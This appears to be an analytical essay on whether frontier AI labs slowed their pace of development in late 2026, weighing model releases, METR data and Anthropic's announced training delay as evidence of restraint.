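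OpenAI gave partners GPT-5.6 in the summer and released GPT-6 Astra in September, after delaying the launch to strengthen its safeguards. By November it had GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic followed its summer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Musk did not seem to be slowing down. He predicted on November 10 that his company's Grok 5 would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (November 2026).

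Other reports of progress also suggest this. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all came out between early October and late November. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is weaker evidence. METR fitted a single line to all the data after February, so the fit can't show whether the rate changed in September.

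Release counts are a poor measure of pace. A lab that improves its model by 12 points in one step has made as much progress as one that releases four models, each three points better than the last. Some releases are cheaper or smaller versions that don't advance the frontier. Neon, for instance, ranked third overall and matched Anthropic's models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. A lab could also speed up while releasing less, by moving chips from serving customers to research.

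Releases also lag behind decisions. Labs had probably started work on many of the autumn's models before anyone endorsed a slowdown. Anthropic's delay affects a model that won't begin pretraining until January at the earliest, so the company's customers won't notice any effect until some time in 2027.

It is also somewhat unclear what the supporters of pacing meant. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, said that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown "to a rate of progress that is still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). On that reading, the labs could speed up considerably and still be pacing if they would otherwise have gone even faster, so comparing the months before and after September could not disprove a claim that they were pacing.

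Anthropic's training delay is therefore the best evidence of actual restraint, because it has a start date and a length, and METR may be able to check it. But it applies to only one model at one company, and by early December none of the other three labs whose leaders had backed a slower pace was known to have announced a similar delay.
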